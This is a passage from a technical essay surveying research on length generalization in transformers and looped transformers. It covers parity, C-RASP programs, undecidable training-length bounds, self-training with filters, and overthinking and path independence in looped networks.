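In principle, human reflection can include any computation. Someone could decide to base her opinion on the output of a program that takes three years to run, and a predictor might then have no quick way to find out what she will think. But hardly anyone forms moral or political views this way, so we can infer little from it about ordinary reflection. Nobody has shown whether ordinary reflection is irreducible or has a shortcut.

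### How far to trust the assumptions

Proving that no shortcut exists is difficult because there are so many methods to rule out. One example is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to cover every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A reader objected in the comments that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, once looked hopeless for the same reason. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler stated it.

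Well-regarded assumptions can also turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is roughly the claim that solving a logical formula with n variables takes time exponential in n. For many years, researchers used it to argue that faster algorithms for other problems were unlikely. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have now refuted it, which lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95%.

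A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson described a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method from the 1960s takes about N log N operations for N data points. OpenAI proved that about N√(log N) are enough, and that methods of the same type can't do better. This shows that a shortcut can go unnoticed for sixty years, and that we can sometimes prove no better one exists. Neither result settles the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹, which is still the best reason to expect that the five cups have no fixed-depth shortcut.

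### Shortcuts that fail on longer processes

Even when a shortcut exists for every length, a network may learn a version that works only on short processes. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 processes, using lists of 100 inputs. On every process, including permutations of five objects, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new lists. The networks were trained on at most a million lists, a tiny fraction of all possible lists, so they can't simply have memorized the answers.

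They then tested the transformers on parity, which is whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A very short shortcut is to add up the list and check whether the total is odd. But the transformers' accuracy fell sharply on lists longer than those in training. It also fell on lists of the usual length with unusually many or few 1s, which suggests that the transformers were counting the 1s but had learned which totals are odd only for totals seen in training.

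In a random list of 100 0s and 1s, the number of 1s is between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time. A network can learn from such lists that 51 is odd without learning anything about 101, which is a typical number of 1s in a list of 200. Changing how the network represents positions in the list helped, but didn't fully solve the problem.

Accuracy also stayed perfect on the same tests for an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a list in order and carries its state forward from one input to the next. For parity, it only needs to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it has just four combinations of state and input to learn, and even short lists contain all four. The transformers also stayed perfect when the researchers trained them to write out each intermediate state and to give more weight to recent text.

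More recent experiments show similar failures. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tests transformers on parity, counting modulo 5 and permutations of three objects. On lists longer than any in training, the transformers were right at most three times in a thousand, while an LSTM made no mistakes. The TC⁰ conjecture can't explain these failures, because all three tasks have fixed-depth shortcuts.

On permutations of five objects, transformers with two and six layers were right on at most 14.4% of lists of length 40, a length within the training range. This is much worse than the result on longer lists from Liu and colleagues, who reported their best run and tried deeper networks, which may be part of the reason. Combining 40 permutations in pairs takes six rounds, so a two-layer network is probably too shallow to use this method.

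*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests why success at one length may not carry over to the next. Transformers trained to compose permutations of five objects seemed to learn a largely separate solution for each length of list, and Mamba did the same to a lesser extent. If a network learns separate solutions for lists of ten and lists of eleven, there is little reason to expect it to have a solution for lists of fifty.

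One response is to give the network some recurrence. A recurrent network needs only a constant number of layers for this task, because the depth of its computation grows with the length of the list. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) adds a feedback layer to a two-layer transformer, giving it 7% more weights. The researchers train it on lists of up to 16 permutations and report that it does better than a standard transformer on longer lists.

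Another approach is to combine the steps outside the network. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* reports that language models usually read a single event correctly but make mistakes when combining many of them. It tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 swaps between rooms. With written-out reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents and five solved at most one. The paper proposes using the language model only to read each event and combining the events exactly in a separate layer.

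## Standard transformers on longer algorithmic problems

Transformers trained on short lists fail at parity on longer ones, but they extrapolate well on some other tasks. Researchers can now predict fairly reliably which tasks these are. Determining how long the training examples must be is much harder, and for one large class of tasks no algorithm can calculate a length that is always enough.

### Early experiments with addition

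According to *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025), Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers failed on longer versions of certain reasoning tasks unless particular prompts led them to write out intermediate steps. Larger models didn't solve the problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones, though models trained on 30-digit numbers had some success with 60-digit ones.

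Part of the difficulty is finding the right digits to add. A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, so it usually needs a position encoding, extra information about where each token is. An absolute encoding has a separate set of numbers for each position, so a network trained on 40 positions has learned nothing about the 41st. A relative encoding depends on the distance between two tokens, but longer inputs contain distances that did not occur in training. Some networks have no position encoding, and their only information about order comes from the fact that each token can draw only on earlier ones.

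In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues gave the tokens of short inputs increasing positions drawn at random from a much larger range. A short input might have positions 3, 8, 21 and so on, up to numbers that only a long input would normally reach. In tests of 6,000 models on 15 tasks, this raised accuracy on unseen lengths by 12% on average.

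Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, combined random positions with three other aids for addition:

- They reversed the digits, so that the network starts with the units and each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry.
- They put the same letter in front of digits that belong together. Before reversal, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1.
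- They used a relative encoding called FIRE, which divides the logarithm of the distance between two tokens by the logarithm of the later token's position. The result stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is.

In the best of ten runs, a network trained to add numbers of up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. The ten runs used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were perfect on sums of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the examples also made a large difference.

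Without long sums to test on, a developer couldn't have told the good runs from the bad ones. Anyone choosing between predictors of three-year deliberations would have the same problem.

### Programs that work at every length

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a criterion for which tasks transformers can extrapolate to longer inputs. It is based on RASP-L, a small programming language in which every line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program can compare tokens, average over earlier ones, or find a token and look at its neighbour, but it can't contain loops or do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

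The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer will probably extrapolate if a simple RASP-L program solves the task at every length and if no shorter program fits the training data but fails at other lengths. The second condition excludes cases like the fixed cutoff in market making.

RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task could not be written in it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) therefore used a related language called C-RASP. Its programs count how many positions so far meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts.

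Two questions about a list of a's and b's show what the criterion predicts. The first, called majority, is whether the list has more a's than b's. A C-RASP program counts the a's and the b's and compares the counts. For the list a, b, a, a, b, the counts are 3 and 2, so the answer is yes. The same program works for a list of a million letters. A transformer can get the answer by averaging, with each a worth 1 and each b worth 0. The average here is 0.6, and any average above 0.5 means yes. The average stays between 0 and 1 for longer lists.

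The second question is parity, or whether the number of a's is odd. C-RASP can count the a's, but it has no operation for finding a remainder, and Huang and colleagues prove that no combination of its operations can replace one. Averaging is also little help, because turning one b into an a always flips the answer but changes the average by only 0.01 in a list of 100 letters and 0.0001 in a list of 10,000. A program could check whether the count is 1, 3, 5, and so on, but longer lists would need longer programs.

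Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested a version of the majority task in which the network names the most common letter in a list, with 52 possible letters. Networks trained on lists of up to 10 letters still had a median accuracy of 50% on lists of 60, where random guessing would give about 2%. On parity, accuracy was no better than chance on lists only five letters longer than those in training.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They found a C-RASP program for 13 of 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers extrapolated to the longer inputs on the 13 tasks but failed on the four without a program.

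One task with no C-RASP program is to say whether the last letter other than e was a b. This task needs only one of the memory cells from the proof by Liu and colleagues, so it has a fixed-depth shortcut. Having a C-RASP program is therefore a better predictor of success in training than having such a shortcut.

C-RASP also can't copy arbitrary text or add numbers in the usual format. The proof for copying divides the input into two halves. A C-RASP program can use only a summary of the first half, and the size of that summary grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For 1,000 letters, the summary is about ten bits times a constant that depends on the program. Copying 1,000 random a's and b's takes 1,000 bits, and the gap grows with longer inputs.

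Some researchers doubt that a task is easy to learn just because a short program can solve it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so training may not find a short program even if one exists.

### How long the training examples must be

Huang and colleagues also proved that, under idealized conditions, transformers eventually extrapolate on tasks that C-RASP can solve. Suppose a learner picks a transformer that is close to the simplest of all those that are correct on every input up to length n/2. A transformer is simpler if it has fewer layers, lower numerical precision, smaller weights and less attention between distant positions. Attention is the part of a layer that lets tokens use information from each other. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up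 to length n.

This works because only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates. Each wrong one fails at some length, so training that includes all these lengths rules them all out. The theorem gives some support to Hubinger's method of assuming that training finds the simplest model that fits the data. However, it doesn't establish how large n must be, and if n is too small, the simplest model may be wrong.

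Izzo and colleagues calculated sufficient lengths for certain one- and two-layer transformers. Their argument replaces a long input with a short one that produces almost the same output. If only proportions matter, a list of 1,000 letters with 600 a's can be replaced by a list of five letters with three a's. Two networks with the same output on the short list must then have nearly the same output on the long one. This replacement fails for parity, because 600 is even and 3 is odd.

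For one layer with limited precision, their bound on the length grows with the inverse square of the permitted error and the sixth power of the number of different tokens. Halving the permitted error can therefore quadruple the bound, and doubling the number of different tokens can multiply it by 64. The bound may be far larger than necessary. In their experiments, the error levelled off as test inputs got longer, and did so at a lower value when the training inputs were longer.

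The short inputs also have to resemble the long ones. Izzo and colleagues point out that if long inputs contain tokens that never appear in short ones, no fixed training length is enough. Similarly, three years of thought could easily produce considerations that appear in no ten-minute discussion.

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) looked for a training length that could be calculated in advance for a whole class of tasks. They found one for one-layer C-RASP programs and for a restricted class of two-layer programs. Whether this was possible for all two-layer programs remained open until Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper.

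### Why no general bound can be calculated

Yang and colleagues frame the question in terms of length complexity. The length complexity f(c) is the smallest number such that any two programs of size at most c that disagree on some input also disagree on an input of length f(c) or less. For example, suppose one program accepts lists with at least 1,000 a's and another rejects every list. They agree on all lists with fewer than 1,000 letters, so if both have size at most c, f(c) is at least 1,000.

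If we could calculate f(c), or any number larger than it, we could learn every task in the class. We would collect the right answers for all inputs up to that length, go through all programs of size at most c, and keep one that matches every answer. This program would be right at every length, because a program that was wrong anywhere would also have given a wrong answer on one of the examples. However, the search would take far too long in practice.

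Yang and colleagues prove that no such calculation is possible for C-RASP programs with two layers. In these programs, a count can depend on other counts, such as the number of positions at which a's have outnumbered b's so far. The proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether an equation such as x² = 2y² + 1 has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no method works for all such equations.

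Every equation of this kind breaks down into smaller ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. The number of times a letter appears in a string can represent the value of a variable. With capital letters in place of the paper's underlined ones, and spaces for readability, the string for 2 × 3 = 6 is:

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The string has two x's, three y's and six z's. A C-RASP program can't multiply, but it can check this string by counting. At each y, the string so far must contain two more z's than Z's, because there are two x's. At each Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. Together with rules about the order of the letters, these checks ensure that every block has as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's.

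A larger program checks the strings for all the small equations in turn and makes sure that each variable has the same value throughout. It accepts at least one string exactly when the original equation has a solution.

Compare the larger program with one that rejects everything. If the equation has no solution, the two programs always agree. If it has one, they disagree on the string that represents the solution, which may be enormously long. With a computable bound on f(c), we could test every string up to the bound, and if the larger program accepted none of them, the equation would have no solution. This would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable, so no such bound can exist.

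The earlier results still hold. Chen and colleagues studied two-layer programs that can't use fixed constants in comparisons, as in "at most four more a's than b's". Izzo and colleagues studied networks that satisfy a smoothness condition that C-RASP programs seem to violate.

### Transformers with fixed precision

Two-layer C-RASP programs correspond to two-layer transformers that round numbers everywhere except inside attention. Real computers also round inside attention. A transformer that does all its calculations at fixed precision can count only up to some limit, and Yang and colleagues show that such a transformer's length complexity is computable.

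*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an intuitive reason. As such a network reads its input, it moves through a finite set of internal states and never returns to one it has left. Once the training inputs are long enough to cover the longest possible chain of states, longer inputs can't reveal any new behaviour. Because of the limit on counting, these networks also can't solve the majority problem at every length.

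The length complexity of fixed-precision transformers is exponential in their size, partly because a network with p bits of precision can recognize whether a list has at least 2^p a's. If p is 16, such a network rejects every list shorter than 65,536 letters, so on those lists it gives the same answers as a network that always answers no.

These results show that if attention isn't rounded, no formula based on a network's size can always give a sufficient training length. If attention is rounded, such a formula exists, but the length it gives may be impractical. A particular network may still extrapolate, because the results concern the hardest tasks in each class. Yang and colleagues mention experiments in which transformers extrapolated from lengths of 40 in training to 500 in testing, although accuracy always fell eventually.

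The number of examples matters as well as their length. If a list can contain at most 50 a's, a C-RASP program for parity only has to check whether the number of a's equals one of the odd numbers up to 49. The criterion therefore predicts success, but transformers fail. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the transformers haven't seen enough examples. In its analysis, the number of examples that guarantees success on this task grows exponentially with the maximum number of a's. For checking whether there are more than k a's, the number grows only polynomially with k.

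Longer examples can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose the inputs are random lists of a's and b's, and Henry and colleagues' calculation gives a longest chain of at most 20 steps. Their guarantee requires at least 20 letters per list. At exactly 20, it can assume only that about one list in a million reaches the end of the chain. With 40 letters, the number of lists required falls by a factor of more than 500,000. Making the lists longer than 40 letters reduces the number much less.

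Trained networks showed the same general pattern when Henry and colleagues tested them on inputs five times longer than those in training. If something similar held for deliberation, a few long records might be more useful than many short ones. But the theory doesn't yet give realistic numbers even for simple tasks.

### Writing out the steps

In the majority and parity experiments of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, the network predicts only the endpoint. Reversed addition is closer to a rollout, because the network writes one digit at a time and can work out the latest carry from the digit it has just written. Transformers have generally extrapolated much further when they could write out intermediate steps like these.

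Counting is one of the simplest examples. Given the numbers 2 and 5, the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5. At each step it only has to find the last number it wrote and add one, or stop if that number is the upper limit. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 50 numbers, and they were nearly perfect on sequences of 100. The training sequences started and ended at random points between 0 and 155, so together the short ones contained every step in the long ones. Networks trained on sequences of a single length didn't extrapolate at all.

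Writing out the steps also helped networks solve parity on longer lists. For the list 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the network starts with "even", writes "odd" at the first 1 and writes "even" at the second. The researchers also labelled the positions so that the network could find each 1. Most networks trained on lists somewhat longer than 35 then made no errors on lists of 50.

However, the steps have to be easy for a transformer. When the task was to find the most common letter, accuracy fell with steps that required a longer RASP-L program than the direct answer did. Even with easy steps, errors can accumulate over a long process.

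Networks can also learn to extrapolate without writing out the steps, if the training data are varied enough. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit, as in 381 + 619 = 1,000. Random sums rarely contain such long carries, and networks trained on them failed completely when tested on longer sums with the longest possible carries. When the digits were written in reverse order, most networks trained on more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums of this kind. When the training data included equal shares of short and long carries, networks extrapolated on ordinary addition too.

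*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) instead repeats steps inside the network, and reports better extrapolation than several standard methods.

### Longer examples of a related task

If long examples of one task aren't available, long examples of a similar task may help. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits. The same networks also learned two parts of addition with up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. In the better runs, full addition then worked up to about 32 digits. Addition didn't extrapolate when trained alone, or when the longer task was copying the first number.

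Results again varied with the starting weights, even with the same data. The method worked best when the two tasks' training lengths differed by at most a factor of two. Getting from ten minutes to three years by doubling would take 18 rounds, and each round would need a related task with known answers at the longer length.

General training may provide some of this help. Cai and colleagues took versions of a small language model from several stages of its original training, which was mostly on ordinary text and code, and trained each on addition or mazes. The later versions extrapolated better, although the model couldn't solve either task before this additional training.

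### Training on the network's own answers

Self-training doesn't require correct answers for problems longer than those in the original training set. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues first trained a network on short problems with correct answers. The network then answered slightly longer problems, and the researchers added its answers to the training data. They repeated this many times, usually making the problems one digit or one move longer each round.

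| Task | What the network writes | Correct answers supplied up to | Reached by self-training | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | The sum, units first | 16 digits | 100 digits, nearly perfect | None |
| Copying | The same string | 10 characters | 120 characters, perfect | None |
| Ordinary addition | The sum, largest digit first | 10 digits | 70 digits, over 98% | Length |
| Multiplication | Intermediate results, then the product | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits, nearly perfect | Length and voting |
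| Shortest path through a maze | Every point on the path | 9 moves | 30 moves | Voting |

Ordinary addition comes closest to predicting an endpoint directly, because the network writes no intermediate results and must account for every carry before writing the first digit. The network still extrapolated to seven times the training length.

The three harder tasks needed filters to remove wrong answers from the new training data. Without filtering, mistakes from one round caused more mistakes in the next, and accuracy on multiplying two six-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven rounds. A length filter drops answers that are much shorter than others in the same batch, because wrong answers often leave out digits or steps. A voting filter compares answers from several networks trained from different starting weights and keeps only those on which most or all of the networks agree. Requiring at least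 four of five networks to agree raised the share of correct answers for multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers from 31% to 93.3%.

Voting works only if the networks tend to make different mistakes. If five predictors of a person's view had all learned the same 50-round cutoff, their shared wrong answers on questions that need more rounds would pass the vote and become data for the next stage of training.

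## Networks that repeat a learned step more often than in training

A looped transformer can handle a harder problem by applying its block of layers more times, without writing out intermediate steps. If the block has learned a step that works anywhere in a process, more repetitions should be enough for a longer process. In practice, extra repetitions help up to a point and then often make the answers worse.

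### Overthinking and path independence

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on easy mazes and other puzzles, and found that the networks could solve harder ones when run for more repetitions. However, running a network for too long can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. According to *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026), Bansal and colleagues found in 2022 that networks avoided overthinking only if they received the original problem again at every repetition, a feature known as recall.

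To see why recall matters, suppose a network's state is a single number, and each repetition halves it and adds 1. The state approaches 2 from any starting point, because each repetition halves its distance from 2. If the problem enters only as the starting number, the network ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

Now suppose each repetition halves the state and adds the input, which is 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and approaches 6. Starting from 100, it goes to 53, 29.5 and 17.75, and also approaches 6. With an input of 4, it would approach 8. The resting state now depends on the input but not on the starting state. Anil and colleagues called this property path independence in 2022, and argued that networks that have it make better use of extra computation.

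Path independence also removes errors. In this example, half of any disturbance to the state remains after one repetition and less than a thousandth after ten, much as an error disappears under the multiply-by-2 rule. This helps only if the resting state is the right answer, which training on short processes may not ensure.

### A window of useful loop counts

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* works out exactly what training does to one simplified looped network. The network's task is to find which points in a graph are connected, using a process in which linked points even out part of the difference between the amounts they hold.

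Let P be the table of numbers that describes one step of this process for every pair of points. Multiplying P by itself m times gives the effect of m steps. Each loop of the network replaces its current table with the table's cube, so it triples the number of steps covered. One loop covers three steps, two loops cover nine, and six loops cover 729. After t loops, the network's output is:

H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

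E is a table in which every entry is 1/N, where N is the number of points. The output would be E if all the points were connected. The number γ depends on the network's weights. If γ is exactly 1, the two E's cancel and the output is P^(3^t), which gets closer to the right answer with every loop.

Training makes γ slightly smaller than 1. Suppose the network trains with K loops. After 3^K steps, the amounts in the training graphs have not quite evened out, and the remaining unevenness counts as error. The network can reduce this error by mixing in a little of E, which is perfectly even. The best value for the training graphs is:

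γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1))

Here, δ is the average squared error left after 3^K steps, summed over the whole table. κ is the average number of separate groups of points in a training graph, minus one. A larger κ keeps γ closer to 1, because E wrongly links points in separate groups, which adds more error when there are many groups.

To decide whether two points are connected, the researchers turn their entry in the output into a score, by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two points' own diagonal entries. A score above 0.5 means yes. The paper proves that a fully trained network gets every pair right if the number of loops T lies between two limits:

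- The lower limit is log₃(ln(3s) / (−ln ρ)), where s is the number of points in the largest group of the test graph. The number ρ is the share of the slowest-fading unevenness that survives one step. This limit depends only on the test graph, and the paper uses it as a measure of the graph's hardness.
- The upper limit is log₃(1 + (3^K − 1) × ln(1 + N/s) / ln(1 + δ/κ)). It depends on training through K, δ and κ. With too many loops, E dominates the output and the network reports connections that don't exist.

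In the paper's main example, the network trains with three loops on eight separate paths of four points each. The test graph is two separate paths of 16 points each. The trained network gets every pair right with six loops but fails with too few or too many.

For this example, δ/κ is about 0.00022 and the two limits are about 5.5 and 10.7, so a fully trained network is certain to succeed with six to ten loops. The formula for H(t) also gives the scores themselves:

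| Loops | Steps covered | Score for the two ends of one path (should be above 0.5) | Score for points on separate paths (should be below 0.5) | Weight on the graph rather than on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 99.8% |
| 6 | 729 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 99.4% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 95% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 61% |
| 11 | 177,147 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 22% |
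| 12 | 531,441 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1% |

Five loops also work here, because the limits are conservative. At the three loops used in training, the weight on the graph is 99.98%, so the bias is almost invisible. While the bias is small, it roughly triples with each further loop, and by twelve loops the network predicts that everything is connected. Like the 50-round cutoff in the market-making example, the bias only matters in longer runs.

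More loops in training reduce the bias, since the amounts then have more time to even out. In a larger experiment with 8,192 points, networks trained on 13-point paths with three loops could solve paths of up to 18 points. Four training loops raised this limit to 56 points, and five raised it to 1,000. With six, the networks solved the longest paths tested, which had 4,096 points. The researchers chose the number of test loops in hindsight, which a user with a new problem couldn't do. But they prove that, if training uses enough loops for its graphs, a number of test loops chosen from those graphs alone works for a wide range of harder graphs.

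When the number of training loops stayed the same, training on longer paths reduced the length of path that networks could solve. With five loops, networks trained on 13-point paths could solve paths of 1,000 points, but those trained on 34-point paths reached only 56 points, and those trained on 93-point paths only 32. Five loops are too few to even out the amounts on a long path, so training mixes in more of E to compensate. Training on records of long deliberations could have a similar effect. If a model can't compute far enough to reach the recorded conclusions, the training may push it towards an average answer.

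With equal amounts of computation and the paper's usual starting weights, training succeeded with up to four loops but made almost no progress with six or eight. Starting with γ very close to 1 solved this, although such a network already does fairly well before any training. The theory assumes a simplified form of attention and unlimited training data.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) found a similar benefit from extra training loops in looped transformers. Accuracy on problems like those in training stopped improving at about two loops, but accuracy on problems outside the training range kept improving up to about 36. A developer who tested only on problems like those in training would therefore have stopped adding loops far too early.

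### How looped networks follow a chain of steps

The connectivity network is simple enough that its behaviour can be calculated. Liang and colleagues studied more typical looped transformers by examining and changing their internal states. Most of their experiments use walks through a graph of entities and relations. A question like "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two steps, first to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. The networks received a starting entity and a list of up to 11 relations, and were trained to predict only the final entity.

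The researchers compared two designs with three layers each:

- The matched network repeats its block once for every token before the answer position, so longer inputs get more repetitions. It receives the input again every time.
- The random-depth network receives the input only at the start. In training, it runs for a random number of repetitions between two and eight, whatever the length of the input.

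The random-depth design, which trains a network with a random number of repetitions, comes from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026). The paper's looped transformers could answer questions with more steps than any in training if they ran for more repetitions. Random-depth training worked better than training with a fixed number of repetitions, but overthinking still limited how many steps the networks could handle.

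Liang and colleagues looked for intermediate answers by applying each network's own output layer to its internal states partway through the computation. They then copied states from one run into another to test whether the network used those answers.

The matched network stores the current entity at the position where the answer will appear. With each repetition, it applies the next relation in the list to that entity and overwrites it with the result. In one test on 19-step walks, the researchers replaced the stored entity just before step 14 with one from a different walk. In 95.2% of cases, the network applied the original walk's fourteenth relation to the other walk's entity. No training walk reached step 14, so the network was reusing the step it had learned.

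The network must also keep its place in the list. Each relation's internal state changes after the network uses it, and this change works as a marker. When the researchers gave the fourteenth relation the state it normally has two repetitions after use, the network tended to skip it, and accuracy on that step fell to 9.4%. Adding a fixed adjustment, calculated from the difference between unused and used states at relations 5 to 11, restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as in an undisturbed run. A random adjustment of the same size had no effect. The marker learned on short lists therefore still works at later positions.

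The random-depth network stores each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that leads to it. On 14-step walks, it gave the correct entity a probability of about 90% to 92% at steps 12 and 13, compared with 95% to 100% at earlier steps. Replacing the state at step 12 with one from another walk changed the entity at step 13 to the expected one in 56% of cases. The same replacement at step 5 changed the final answer as expected in 73% of cases.

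Experiments on this network also showed that an intermediate answer can remain readable after the network can no longer use it. The researchers took the stored entity from step 2 and put it at a later position. A newly computed copy led to the expected next entity with a probability of 0.65. With a copy from five repetitions later, the probability was only 0.04, even though the output layer could still identify the old entity in 96.9% of cases. A fixed adjustment to the older copy raised the probability to 0.70. Evidence that a network still represents the right intermediate answers therefore doesn't show that it can continue from them.

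### Why long chains fail

Both networks eventually failed as the walks got longer. The figures for the random-depth network use the best number of repetitions, chosen in hindsight.

| Steps in the walk | Matched network | Random-depth network |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (longest in training) | 100% | 97% |
| 19 | 70% | 41% |
| 29 | 2% | 3% |

More repetitions didn't fix the random-depth network's errors. On 19-step walks, its accuracy was highest after 15 repetitions and fell to 23% after 30. For the first 11 steps of a 29-step walk, the average probability of the correct intermediate entities also fell, from 0.77 after 11 repetitions to 0.54 after 30.

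Liang and colleagues tested the matched network on 19-step walks, then added ten more relations to the end of each list. The first 19 steps were the same, but accuracy on steps 12 to 19 fell from 84.0% to 5.5%. The answer position can draw on the whole list, so the extra relations disturb the entity stored there. When the researchers replaced the answer position's state just before each step with its state from the shorter run, accuracy rose to 83.6%. Much of the failure at these steps therefore came from the longer input rather than the number of steps.

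The matched network's marker also weakens with distance. The difference between unused and used relations, measured along the direction that separates them on short lists, fell from 28 at relation 11 to 9 at relation 23.

Neither network reliably recovers from mistakes. The matched network gave a wrong intermediate answer before the last step in 21 of 64 walks of 19 steps. Two of these 21 walks later produced a correct intermediate answer, but neither stayed correct, and only one of the 21 ended with the right final answer. On 29-step walks, all 64 went wrong. Although 22 briefly returned to the correct entity, none stayed correct or ended correctly.

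The network usually wasn't following the path from its wrong entity. On the 29-step walks, its most probable entity at the first error had an average probability of only about 3.5%, which suggests that the network had lost track of the walk altogether.

The designs help explain why recovery is rare. The matched network overwrites its only working copy of the current entity, so it has no earlier entity to return to. The random-depth network keeps earlier entities, but they become unusable as they age. Each relation also leads different entities to different entities, so a network that made one mistake and then followed every relation correctly would still end in the wrong place. The chance of failure therefore grows with every step.

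### Right answers without the intended steps

When later steps merge different states, as in the modulo 6 example, a network can reach the right endpoint without tracking every state. Liang and colleagues looked for this effect by training both networks on lists of multipliers with eight moduli, then testing them on longer lists.

| Modulus | Type | Matched network | Random-depth network |
|---|---|---|---|
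| 11 | Prime | Succeeds | Fails |
| 19 | Prime | Fails | Fails |
| 29 | Prime | Fails | Fails |
| 25 | Composite | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 30 | Composite | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 35 | Composite | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 40 | Composite | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 50 | Composite | Succeeds | Fails |

Both networks succeeded more often with composite moduli, where states can merge. The size of the modulus can't explain the pattern, because both networks failed with 19 but succeeded with 25, 30, 35 and 40.

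Factors other than merging also affect success. In another task, each step applied one of several functions to a state. The random-depth network succeeded with 8 possible functions and failed with 16, whether or not some functions merged states. The matched network succeeded in every version of that task and in all six versions of the graph task, where nothing merges. The two networks differ in several ways besides their repetitions and recall, so the experiments don't show which difference made the matched network more reliable.

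The internal states suggest that success with composite moduli can come from a shortcut. With modulus 11, the matched network's intermediate numbers were readable for most of the computation. With modulus 50, its final answers were also right, but the correct intermediate numbers became readable only near the end. The network may have represented the earlier numbers in a form that the output layer can't read, or it may not have computed them at all, since the answer often doesn't depend on them.

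This makes success on long processes harder to interpret. Suppose a model correctly predicts what people conclude after a month of thought. It might have learned how they reason, or its predictions might be right only because early considerations no longer matter by the end of the month. In the second case, the model could fail when something a person noticed on the first day still decides her view.

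### Conditions for a stable answer

Labovich judges a looped network by whether it reaches the right answer and stays there. If the state no longer changes, extra repetitions can't do any harm, so a user doesn't need to know exactly when to stop. The paper gives three conditions for this to work:

- The resting state must attract nearby states, so that small errors shrink.
- It must depend on the problem.
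- The network must have these properties over a broad range of weights, because training could easily miss a narrow one.

Recall is important for the second condition. A network without it applies the same rule to every problem, so its weights alone determine which resting states exist. Labovich proves that, for almost all settings of the weights, these states are isolated points. The input determines only where the computation starts, and therefore which of these states it can reach.

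Training such a network to make the right selection is also difficult. If the resting state attracts nearby states, the effect of a small change in the input shrinks exponentially with repetition, which leaves almost no information about how to improve the network. If the resting state repels them, the network almost never reaches it.

The connectivity network has no recall, so it receives the graph only at the start. If γ is below 1, its output approaches E for every graph, and the answer it settles on contains no information about the graph. It would settle on the right groups only if γ were exactly 1.

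Labovich tested small looped transformers on chess problems, Sudoku and running totals of binary digits, and selected those most accurate on hard problems after 500 repetitions. For the running totals, the networks trained on lists of 32 digits and were tested on lists of 512. Every version without recall scored 0%. On chess and Sudoku, networks without recall solved some of the harder problems, but far fewer than networks with recall.

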